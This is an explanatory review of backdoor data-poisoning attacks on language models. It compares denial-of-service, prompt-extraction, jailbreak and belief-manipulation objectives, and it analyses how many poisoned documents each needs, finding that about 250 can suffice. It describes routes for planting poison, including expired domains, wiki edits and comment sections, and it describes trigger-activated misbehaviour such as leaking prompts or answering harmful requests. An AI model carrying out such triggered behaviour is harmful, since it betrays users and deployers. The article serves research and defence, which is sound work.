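# Why some backdoor poisoning attacks on language models need more poisoned data than others

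## Background: backdoors, attack objectives and two ways to measure a dose of poison

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker only needs to write or alter some of the examples that the developer will later train on, and doesn't need access to the finished model or the computers it runs on. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea in deep neural networks to image classification, where an attacker digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures so that the network would misread signs with the sticker. The tampering is hard to notice because the network behaves normally on ordinary pictures. A *backdoor* is behaviour that is trained into a model but appears only under a chosen condition. The *trigger* is the string or condition in the input that activates the backdoor.

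In large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the trigger is usually a short piece of text, and the behaviour can range from printing random characters to leaking a prompt. Researchers have planted one such backdoor with 250 documents. In the only pretraining experiment that compared several kinds of attack, a far larger dose did not measurably reduce safety when the aim was to make the model answer harmful requests. Researchers have not settled why the two results differ so much.

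### From web text to assistant

Developers build a language model in stages, and different people can reach the data at each stage.

*Pretraining* comes first and takes by far the longest. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the same style but does not reliably follow instructions or consistently refuse any kind of request.

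*Post-training* turns that text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict good responses to a collection of prompts. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on those pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then rewards the main model for high scores. Many pipelines now finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) attributes form to SFT, taste to preference tuning, and judgement to the program that checks the answers. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer adds such requests to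 the data together with refusals, or marks the safer of two answers as the better one.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the relative scale of the training stages, because it documents each one for an openly released model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, and on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training followed, with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

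Outsiders can most easily poison a model through its pretraining text, because so much of it comes from pages that strangers can change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes how an attacker can take over expired web domains that a published dataset still points to, or edit a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken for use in datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) examines comment sections. A planted comment reaches the training corpus only if the page accepts comments, the text-extraction software keeps the comment, and the page passes the developer's quality filters. Graf and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of these three steps and estimated that comments could carry poison into the corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages.

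Unwanted text of this sort has already reached training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that website owners use to waste AI crawlers' time or feed them false information. They found it in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora, and found one page of it in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. These tools do not plant backdoors, but their output enters training data by the same route that a backdoor document would.

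Post-training data are harder to reach. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe them as usually private and curated, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often depend on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for their instruction data. The system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who have opted in among the sources of training data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor in reinforcement-learning data with about 200 examples, regardless of the dataset's size. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, see a trade-off, because access to post-training data makes an attack more potent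 but an outsider is less likely to get it.

### What the attacker wants the trigger to do

The *attack objective* is the behaviour the attacker is after. Zhang and colleagues tested four.

A *denial-of-service* backdoor makes the model produce gibberish. For example, if someone pastes in a train timetable that contains the trigger and asks for a summary, the model replies with random characters. A publisher might want this to stop chatbots from reusing its pages.

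A *context-extraction* backdoor makes the model repeat its prompt or other private context. Suppose a museum runs a chatbot with hidden instructions to mention the gift shop. A visitor who types the trigger sees those instructions word for word.

A *jailbreak* backdoor makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In a mild case, an assistant refuses to write a cruel poem about a classmate, but writes it when the same request includes the trigger.

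*Belief manipulation* has no trigger. The attacker wants the model to give everyone who asks the same wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. This makes it a poisoning attack but not a backdoor. Because the model does not have to learn when to misbehave, comparisons of how much poisoned data attacks need should treat belief manipulation somewhat separately.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds another objective, a *language-switching* backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model change from English to German. This attack has no practical value to an attacker. The researchers chose it as a test case because the result is easy to score and hardly depends on how capable the model is.

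The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. Each objective needs its own test for that behaviour. For gibberish, Zhang and colleagues scored each reply with a second language model and counted it as a success when that model gave the average token a probability below 1%. For context extraction, they measured how much of the prompt the reply reproduced, taking the best of ten tries. For jailbreaks, they ran a safety classifier over the replies and compared the poisoned model with a clean one, because a clean model can give unsafe answers too. This can make a weak jailbreak effect harder to detect than a weak gibberish effect. ASRs for different objectives are therefore not directly comparable.

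ASR also depends on the number of tries. Hu and colleagues' main measure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. They reason that a deployed system will receive the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the single-try ASR would be 5% and the 32-try ASR about 81%.

A useful backdoor also stays hidden when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues check this with *clean accuracy*, the share of ordinary prompts on which the model behaves normally, and *near-trigger accuracy*, the same share for prompts containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger.

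A backdoor also has to survive later training on clean data, a property called *persistence*. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with unpoisoned models. This is a low bar, because an attack can meet it and still fail on most prompts.

### Count and rate

There are two natural ways to state how much poison an attacker used. The *poison count* is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. The *poisoning rate* is poisoned data as a share of all training data, here measured in tokens. The conversion is

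poisoning rate = (poison count × tokens per poisoned document) ÷ tokens in the whole corpus.

The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% of a corpus of 260 billion. The attacker does the same work in both cases, but the poisoning rate is more than 20 times lower in the larger corpus.

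When every model in an experiment trains on a corpus of the same size, count and rate rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one is used. The choice matters a great deal when someone applies a result to a larger model with a larger corpus.

An attack's *sample complexity* is the smallest poison count that reaches a stated ASR under stated conditions. To find it, researchers plot a *dose-response curve*, which shows ASR at each dose with everything else held fixed, and read off where the curve crosses the chosen level. A failed run at one dose gives only a lower bound on the sample complexity, and only for that setup.

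Experimental conditions can greatly affect the attack success rate (ASR), even when the number of poisoned examples stays the same. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, that held fixed the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples. Only the choice of which examples to poison from a common pool varied, and ASR ranged from 3% to 80%. If one objective appears to need more poisoned samples than another, the cause could therefore be the objective itself or how well someone chose the examples.

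### Why a fixed rate means more documents for a larger model

Larger models normally train on more text, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) give the usual guide to how much more in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data to find the best combination for a fixed amount of computation. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. They estimated about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 205 billion for one with 10 billion. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test it.

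The reason for a constant ratio is short enough to give. Write *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the prediction error of a trained model as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little data. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The error is lowest where α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. When the two exponents are equal, this gives *D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the budget. The fitted exponents are close. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which α is about 0.35 and *B* has to be about 2.85 times *A* for the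 ratio to be 20.

If *D* = 20*N* in the conversion formula, the number of poisoned documents at a fixed rate grows in proportion to model size, so holding the number fixed makes the rate fall in inverse proportion to model size. The table assumes documents of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Corpus at 20 tokens per parameter | 250 documents as a rate | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
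| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.00003% | about 833,000 |

Readers who measure poison as a rate will conclude from the last column that large models are hard to poison, while those who look at the count of 250 documents will not. Experiments are needed to determine which interpretation is right.

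Twenty tokens per parameter is also low by current standards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train many models well past this ratio, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saw 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, or about 170 per parameter. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, that phase would include more than three million poisoned documents of the same length.

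### Where the extra cost could come from

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in its summary of the 250-document experiment that earlier work had found some behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, harder to plant than denial of service. It left open whether a small, near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough to plant those behaviours. We therefore need to find out whether the amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs depends on the attacker's objective and, if it does, which part of the process requires the extra data.

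Producing harmful answers may be harder to learn than producing random characters, because the answers have to be coherent and on topic. The model may also have trouble linking the behaviour to the trigger if the poisoned documents give it little reason to treat the trigger as informative. Or the backdoor may form readily during pretraining but not survive post-training, where the safety data directly train the model not to comply with harmful requests but have no particular bearing on gibberish.

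These three explanations lead to different predictions. If learning the behaviour is the obstacle, jailbreak backdoors should need less poisoned data as models become more capable. If linking the behaviour to the trigger is the obstacle, the design of the poisoned documents should matter more than their number. If surviving safety training is the obstacle, a developer who does less of that training will have less protection. Researchers who test only the finished assistant cannot distinguish these explanations, because in each case the trigger fails to produce a harmful answer.

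## Four objectives at the same poisoning rate: which backdoors worked and which failed

The idea that jailbreak backdoors need more poisoned data than other backdoors comes from a single set of experiments, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented in revised form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They poisoned the same share of the pretraining data for each of four attack objectives, put every model through the same clean post-training, and then measured how much of each attack remained. Denial of service, context extraction and belief manipulation all had a measurable effect after post-training, but the jailbreak did not. Zhang and colleagues suggested that models need more examples to learn the jailbreak.

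### One corpus, one dose, one post-training recipe

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, using the code for OLMo, an earlier generation of the Olmo 3 family. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, came from the attacker. That is more than 200 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues give no document counts. At the average length that Souly and colleagues used, 100 million tokens would make about 60,000 documents, but the real number was probably higher because Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were short conversations.

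All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the same poisoning rate meant the same amount of poisoned data for the smallest and largest models.

The imagined attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, cannot choose when the poison appears in training, and has no influence on post-training. All the poison consisted of demonstration documents, which show the behaviour in a sample conversation. An outsider would not know which chat format the developer will use, so none of these conversations used the finished assistant's format. The backdoor therefore had to carry over to a format that was absent from the poisoned data.

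Zhang and colleagues post-trained the models with SFT and then DPO, using the same two public datasets for both. They used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, to make the models helpful, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers, to make them safe. For SFT, they used only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF. Some of the preferred answers are unsafe, so the researchers removed those that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged. They later used the same classifier to score the jailbreak, so any kind of harmful answer it misses could have remained in the safety data and also gone uncounted in the results.

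### Gibberish, leaked prompts and wrong beliefs

Denial of service was the clearest success. The researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions from a public dataset and checked whether the reply was gibberish. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of these prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on the same measure, so a developer who ran standard tests without knowing the trigger would probably not notice the backdoor.

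Denial of service was also the only objective for which Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate. Pretraining is expensive, so they picked their most potent attack and trained models of all five sizes at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% as well. The 0.01% models behaved much like the 0.1% models. The backdoor was clearly effective and persistent from 0.001% upwards, which is one million tokens in this corpus. Because the rates differed by factors of ten, the results only place the threshold somewhere between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. The original rate of 0.1% was therefore at least 100 times what denial of service needed.

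For context extraction, the score was the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the reply (gaps allowed), divided by the length of the prompt. A score of 1 means the whole prompt leaked. Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a demanding baseline, a handcrafted request designed to get a clean model to reveal its prompt. The handcrafted attack leaked more in the 604-million-parameter model. The backdoor leaked more in models larger than 1 billion parameters, and its lead grew as the attacker took more samples.

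In the October 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues took this size effect as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In the ICLR version, they suggest more narrowly that larger models follow instructions better and so may be easier to attack in this particular way. The narrower explanation fits the data better, because the other three objectives showed no clear pattern with model size.

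Belief manipulation covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the false claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, the researchers wrote 50 questions, put 40 in the training data and kept ten for testing. They gave the model each test question with two prepared answers and checked which one it assigned the higher probability. Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The increase was only a few percentage points, much smaller than the effect of the denial-of-service attack, which turned nearly every triggered reply into gibberish.

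### What the jailbreak trigger did

Zhang and colleagues tested the jailbreak by appending the trigger to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. The poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean models given the same prompts.

In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that ordinary safety fine-tuning overwrites the jailbreak backdoor, which implies that the backdoor worked after pretraining. In the ICLR version, they withdrew that explanation of the same experiment. They instead attributed the failure to the models' difficulty learning the behaviour in the first place, because at 0.1% poison the models could not reliably give coherent answers to unsafe requests even before safety training.

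There is little evidence for the second explanation. A jailbreak is hard to measure in a base model because the model does not refuse consistently, so the trigger has little refusal to overcome. Souly and colleagues could measure denial of service and language switching during pretraining because neither depends on refusal. Zhang and colleagues relied on sample outputs for the stage before post-training. In their printed samples from 7-billion-parameter models, the context-extraction model repeats its prompt almost word for word, and the belief-manipulation model argues fluently for the attacker's preferred printer. The jailbreak model starts as if to comply but then becomes incoherent. That agrees with the revised explanation, but one printed sample cannot show how often the model failed.

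The trigger still affected the finished jailbreak models, which frequently produced broken text when it was present. In one printed pair of replies to a harmful request, the clean model's reply is safe, while the poisoned model's is incoherent, with what the researchers call "hints of unsafety". So the models had learned that the trigger calls for a different kind of reply, but not how to write that reply.

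Zhang and colleagues compared a poisoned model with a clean one, both with the trigger, but did not report how safely the jailbreak models behaved without it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change is due to the trigger and how much is due to training on 100 million tokens of harmful conversation. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, which is evidence against broad damage, but those benchmarks do not test replies to harmful requests.

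Zhang and colleagues thought their models might be too weak for the task. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. On ARC Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, it scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. Even the clean model's printed reply to the harmful request is muddled. A model that struggles to answer any question coherently will also struggle to answer a harmful one, whatever it has learned about the trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not rule out that a more capable model with enough poisoned data could learn the full pattern.

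### A failure at one dose

Zhang and colleagues tested the jailbreak backdoor only at a 0.1% poisoning rate, so they did not measure how much more poison it would need to work. The table shows what the experiments imply about each objective. As in their paper, "works" means that the backdoor had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO.

| Objective | Poisoning rates tried | Result after SFT and DPO | Rate needed in this set-up |
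|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001%, 0.0001% | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts at 0.1%; clear effect from 0.001% | 0.001% or less |
| Context extraction | 0.1% | More leakage than a handcrafted attack in models larger than 1 billion parameters | 0.1% or less in those models |
| Belief manipulation | 0.1% | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answers | 0.1% or less |
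| Jailbreak | 0.1% | No measurable rise in unsafe replies | More than 0.1%, if any rate works |

If we take the first and last rows at face value, the jailbreak needs over 100 times as much poison as denial of service. The experiments set no upper limit on that ratio, because the jailbreak might work at 0.2%, at 5%, or at no rate at all in models this weak. The table also doesn't show whether context extraction needs more poison than denial of service. Nobody in this experiment tested context extraction at 0.001%, and it might work there too.

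Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 model checkpoints, which matches one run for each of seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages. The jailbreak was therefore not repeated at any size, but it failed at all five, which makes an unlucky run an unlikely explanation. A small effect is harder to exclude. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. If a clean model gave unsafe replies to 20% of them and each model answered each request once, the difference between two such models would vary by about 11 percentage points in either direction by chance alone (a 95% range). The data can therefore rule out a jailbreak that works most of the time, but not one that adds a few percentage points to the rate of unsafe replies.

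### The tests were not equally hard

Part of the gap between objectives may come from how the researchers scored them. Almost any noisy output meets the 1% threshold for gibberish (a *perplexity* above 100). For belief manipulation, the model only had to assign a higher probability to one prepared sentence than to another, without writing anything.

A jailbreak counts as successful only if the model reacts to the trigger and writes a coherent, on-topic reply containing content that the classifier labels unsafe. The broken replies that the jailbreak trigger produced failed this test, though some might well have counted as successes if the researchers had scored them for gibberish.

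The context extraction score also can't be compared directly with the gibberish rate, because it measures average leakage rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. An average leakage of 50% could mean that half of every prompt leaked, or that half of the prompts leaked completely and the rest not at all.

Errors by the classifier add to the difficulty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out how such errors distort a measured success rate. Let α be the true share of harmful replies. Let TPR be the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. On average, the measured rate is then

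measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the classifier has the same TPR and FPR for both models, its errors shrink the measured difference between them without reversing it. If those rates differ between models, the comparison can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful replies half the time. With a classifier that is 80% accurate on each, the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems.

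This matters for the jailbreak because the poisoned models wrote stranger text than the clean ones. In a hypothetical example, a clean model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 26%. A poisoned model gives harmful replies 30% of the time, but the classifier catches only 60% of them because they are so garbled. With the same rate of false alarms, the measured rate is 25%, so a real rise of ten points looks like a fall of one. The error could also run the other way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work in which commonly used classifiers wrongly counted a model's made-up replies as successful jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues give no error rates for Llama Guard 2 on degenerate text, so we don't know the direction of any bias in their experiment. It is also debatable whether a garbled harmful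 reply should count, since it would be of little use to the attacker.

### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker more tries at context extraction than at the jailbreak. They scored context extraction on the best of ten tries, but for the jailbreak they reported the share of all replies that were unsafe.

If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

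1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A backdoor that works 1% of the time looks very different under different counting rules:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that this effect undermines. Its researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, but they allowed their method 392 replies per request and the rival only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a small Llama 2 chat model requests from a set meant to be harmful, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least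 one reply counted as a success.

A success rate over many tries is appropriate when an attacker can resend the trigger to a chatbot or hide it on a web page with thousands of readers. Comparing it with a single-try rate for another objective is misleading.

One kind of rate also can't be converted into the other, because *p* differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose two backdoors both succeed on 10% of single tries. The first has a 10% chance on every prompt, so its ten-try rate is 65%. The second always works on one prompt in ten and never on the others, so its ten-try rate is still 10%. Converting a many-try rate into a single-try rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Hu and colleagues report a 32-try rate of 10.5% for one backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. That figure alone is consistent with an average single-try rate anywhere between 0.35% and 10.5%. They also publish the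 single-try rates, which is the best way to avoid the problem.

Ten tries per request might have revealed an effect from the jailbreak backdoor if clean models had almost never given unsafe replies. Suppose the trigger raised the chance of an unsafe reply on each try from 1% to 3% for every request. A single-try test would show a difference of two points, which chance could easily hide. A test that counted requests with at least one unsafe reply in ten tries would show about 10% against 26%. Extra tries would obscure the effect if models often gave unsafe replies without the trigger. If the trigger raised the chance from 30% to 32%, both ten-try rates would be above 97%, and the difference would be smaller than the two points in a single-try test. The single-try rate is the safer choice for models that sometimes give unsafe replies anyway, but it makes a weak backdoor easy to miss.

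### A partial replication

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated part of the study as one of ten experiments in a single pretraining run. To save money, they mixed the data for all ten experiments into one corpus, where it made up 1.8% of the tokens, instead of training a new model for each question. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters, used the newer OLMo 2 design and was trained on 210 billion tokens.

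They planted two of the original backdoors in that model, each with its own trigger, and generated the poisoned data with Zhang and colleagues' code. The poison for context extraction made up 0.1% of the training data, as in the original experiment. The poison for denial of service made up only 0.01%, because the original sweep had shown that this backdoor didn't need 0.1%. Both backdoors worked. The context-extraction trigger made the model leak a much larger share of its prompts, and the denial-of-service trigger made it produce gibberish far more often. The triggers had no such effect on a clean model with the same starting parameters and otherwise the same training data. Without the triggers, the poisoned model behaved much like the clean one.

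Because the ten experiments shared one training run, one could have influenced another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and found no significant changes in the results of the others. The ten experiments together, including the two backdoors, also had little effect on the model as a whole, lowering its accuracy on a set of held-out benchmark questions from 55.5% to 55.2%.

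The replication also covered smaller and larger models, and context extraction worked even at 179 million parameters. This seems to conflict with the original finding that the attack was weak at 604 million, but the two studies used different comparisons. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether the trigger made a model leak more than a clean model did, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether it beat a handcrafted attack after post-training. A small model can learn to copy its prompt and still leak less than a handcrafted attack would extract.

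Bordt and Pawelczyk tested their models straight after pretraining, with no SFT or DPO. Their results therefore confirm that these two backdoors form at these rates but don't show whether they persist. They also didn't test belief manipulation or the jailbreak. Their main model was trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues' largest model, so testing the jailbreak on it would have been a good way to check whether the attack had failed because the original models had too little training.

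## How many documents a simple backdoor needs, and why the count matters more than the percentage

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results cannot show whether a backdoor needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents. Souly and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the amount of clean text. They found that 250 documents planted a denial-of-service backdoor at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

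### Seventy-two models and three doses

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text, for eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each version with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

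The researchers tested a model by having it continue 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for random tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly degraded by that point. They set this threshold by eye, but it hardly affects the result because the successful attacks ended far above it.

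No model reliably acquired the backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did with 250 or 500. In those runs, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The table gives approximate readings from Anthropic's published curves for the 250-document runs.

| Parameters | Clean corpus | 250 documents as a rate | Poisoned documents seen when the effect began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
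|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The same 250 poisoned documents had a stronger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the smallest one. If the percentage of poisoned data were what mattered, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

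The readings also suggest why 100 documents failed. The other models began to respond only after more than 100 poisoned documents, so a model that saw 100 in total probably finished training just before it would have responded. With 500 documents, all four sizes started to respond after 100 to 125, about a quarter of the way through training, and ended with similar rises of 355 to 460. The sample complexity of this backdoor in this set-up therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and the researchers tested no numbers in between.

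This agrees well with the earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues placed the threshold for denial of service between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250, or about 420,000. The poisoning rates look much less alike. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect at 0.0001%, while 0.00016% was enough in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model.

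### Larger models might hide some dilution

In the main comparison, model size and corpus size grow together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so they may need fewer poisoned documents. Extra clean text could raise the required count while the larger model lowers it, and the two effects could roughly cancel. The count would then stay constant only for developers who scale models and data together.

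Training the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text helps rule out strong dilution by clean text, because it changes the corpus while holding the model size fixed. In all three corpora, perplexity began its main climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller models and 100 to 200 in the larger ones. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of poisoned documents, the largest corpus would have required four times as many as the smallest.

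These ranges are wide enough to hide a modest effect, and there may be one in the 13-billion-parameter runs. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on 100 to 125 of them and about 60 billion tokens in total. With 250, it appeared after 140 to 150 of them and about 150 billion tokens. The model needed perhaps a quarter more poisoned documents when it had trained on about two and a half times as much clean text. "Near-constant" is therefore a better description than "constant", though these are rough readings from averaged curves, and the model was also at a different stage of training in the two cases.

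The evidence for smaller models is also a little messier than for larger ones. Early in training, the trigger alone raised the perplexity of the 600-million-parameter models' output, probably because a barely trained model handles any unfamiliar string badly. This effect faded before the real backdoor appeared, but a researcher who tested only an early checkpoint could mistake it for a working backdoor.

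### Changing the mix in a partly trained model

Training a large model from scratch for every mixture of clean and poisoned data would cost too much, so Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, an openly released family of models with saved copies from many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned data added.

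The objective in this experiment was language switching, which, unlike gibberish, still requires the model to write sensible text. The researchers trained for 300 steps with 1,024 examples per step. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, or about 300 to 15,000.

Attack success followed roughly the same curve across runs when plotted against the number of poisoned examples seen so far. A model with a lower poisoning rate trained on much more clean text before reaching a given count, but it was about as likely to switch language once it got there. The equation fitted to these experiments includes the number of poisoned examples but not the size of the dataset.

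Three hundred steps is about 0.2% of Pythia's full training, so this experiment mainly tests whether clean examples mixed in with the poison interfere with the attack. To test whether longer clean training makes a model more resistant, the researchers took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on batches made entirely of poison. They used the same learning rate for all three, so only the amount of earlier training differed. The attack reached a high success rate on all three copies after four batches, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. At the models' original learning rates, the attack needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

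### Packing poison together makes it less efficient

How the poisoned examples were distributed made some difference. A training algorithm processes a batch of examples, averages the parameter changes computed from them, and then updates the model once, which is called a *gradient step*. Souly and colleagues varied both the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

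The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples however often poisoned batches appeared, but it needed more in total when each of those batches contained more of them. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and so learns less from 500 poisoned examples in one batch than from the same 500 spread over many batches.

Each poisoned example should have less effect when many are packed into one batch than when they are spread across several. The same version of the model processes every example in a batch, so the 500th poisoned example produces much the same correction as the first. In separate batches, each example acts on a model that the earlier ones have already changed. Common training algorithms also limit the size of a single update, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the parameters five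 times as far. Souly and colleagues did not test these explanations separately and leave the question open.

The effect probably matters little for an attacker who plants documents on the web. At Pythia's batch size of about two million tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens makes about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through it at random, nearly every one will be the only poisoned document in its batch. But the effect matters for anyone comparing experiments, because a researcher who puts many poisoned documents in each batch of a short training run may overestimate how many a real attacker needs.

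### Why clean text dilutes a rare trigger so little

A language model learns which text is likely to follow each context, rather than one average behaviour for the whole corpus. A larger corpus therefore doesn't dilute poisoned documents the way a larger tank of water dilutes a drop of dye.

Suppose a corpus contains *m* poisoned documents with the trigger, along with *n* clean documents, and that a share *q* of the clean ones happen to contain the same string. Of all the documents in which the model meets the trigger, the poisoned share is

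*m* / (*m* + *qn*).

Training pushes the model's predictions after the trigger towards whatever usually follows it in the data. The fraction of the trigger's occurrences that are followed by gibberish therefore matters much more than the fraction of documents that are poisoned. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, gibberish follows it every time the model sees it, whether the corpus holds ten million other documents or ten billion.

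Learning the association still takes many examples, because each gradient step changes the model only slightly. The model starts with a strong general tendency to continue text coherently, and each poisoned document slightly strengthens an exception to it. Training on clean documents without the trigger creates no pressure to weaken this exception, because the exception doesn't affect how well the model predicts them.

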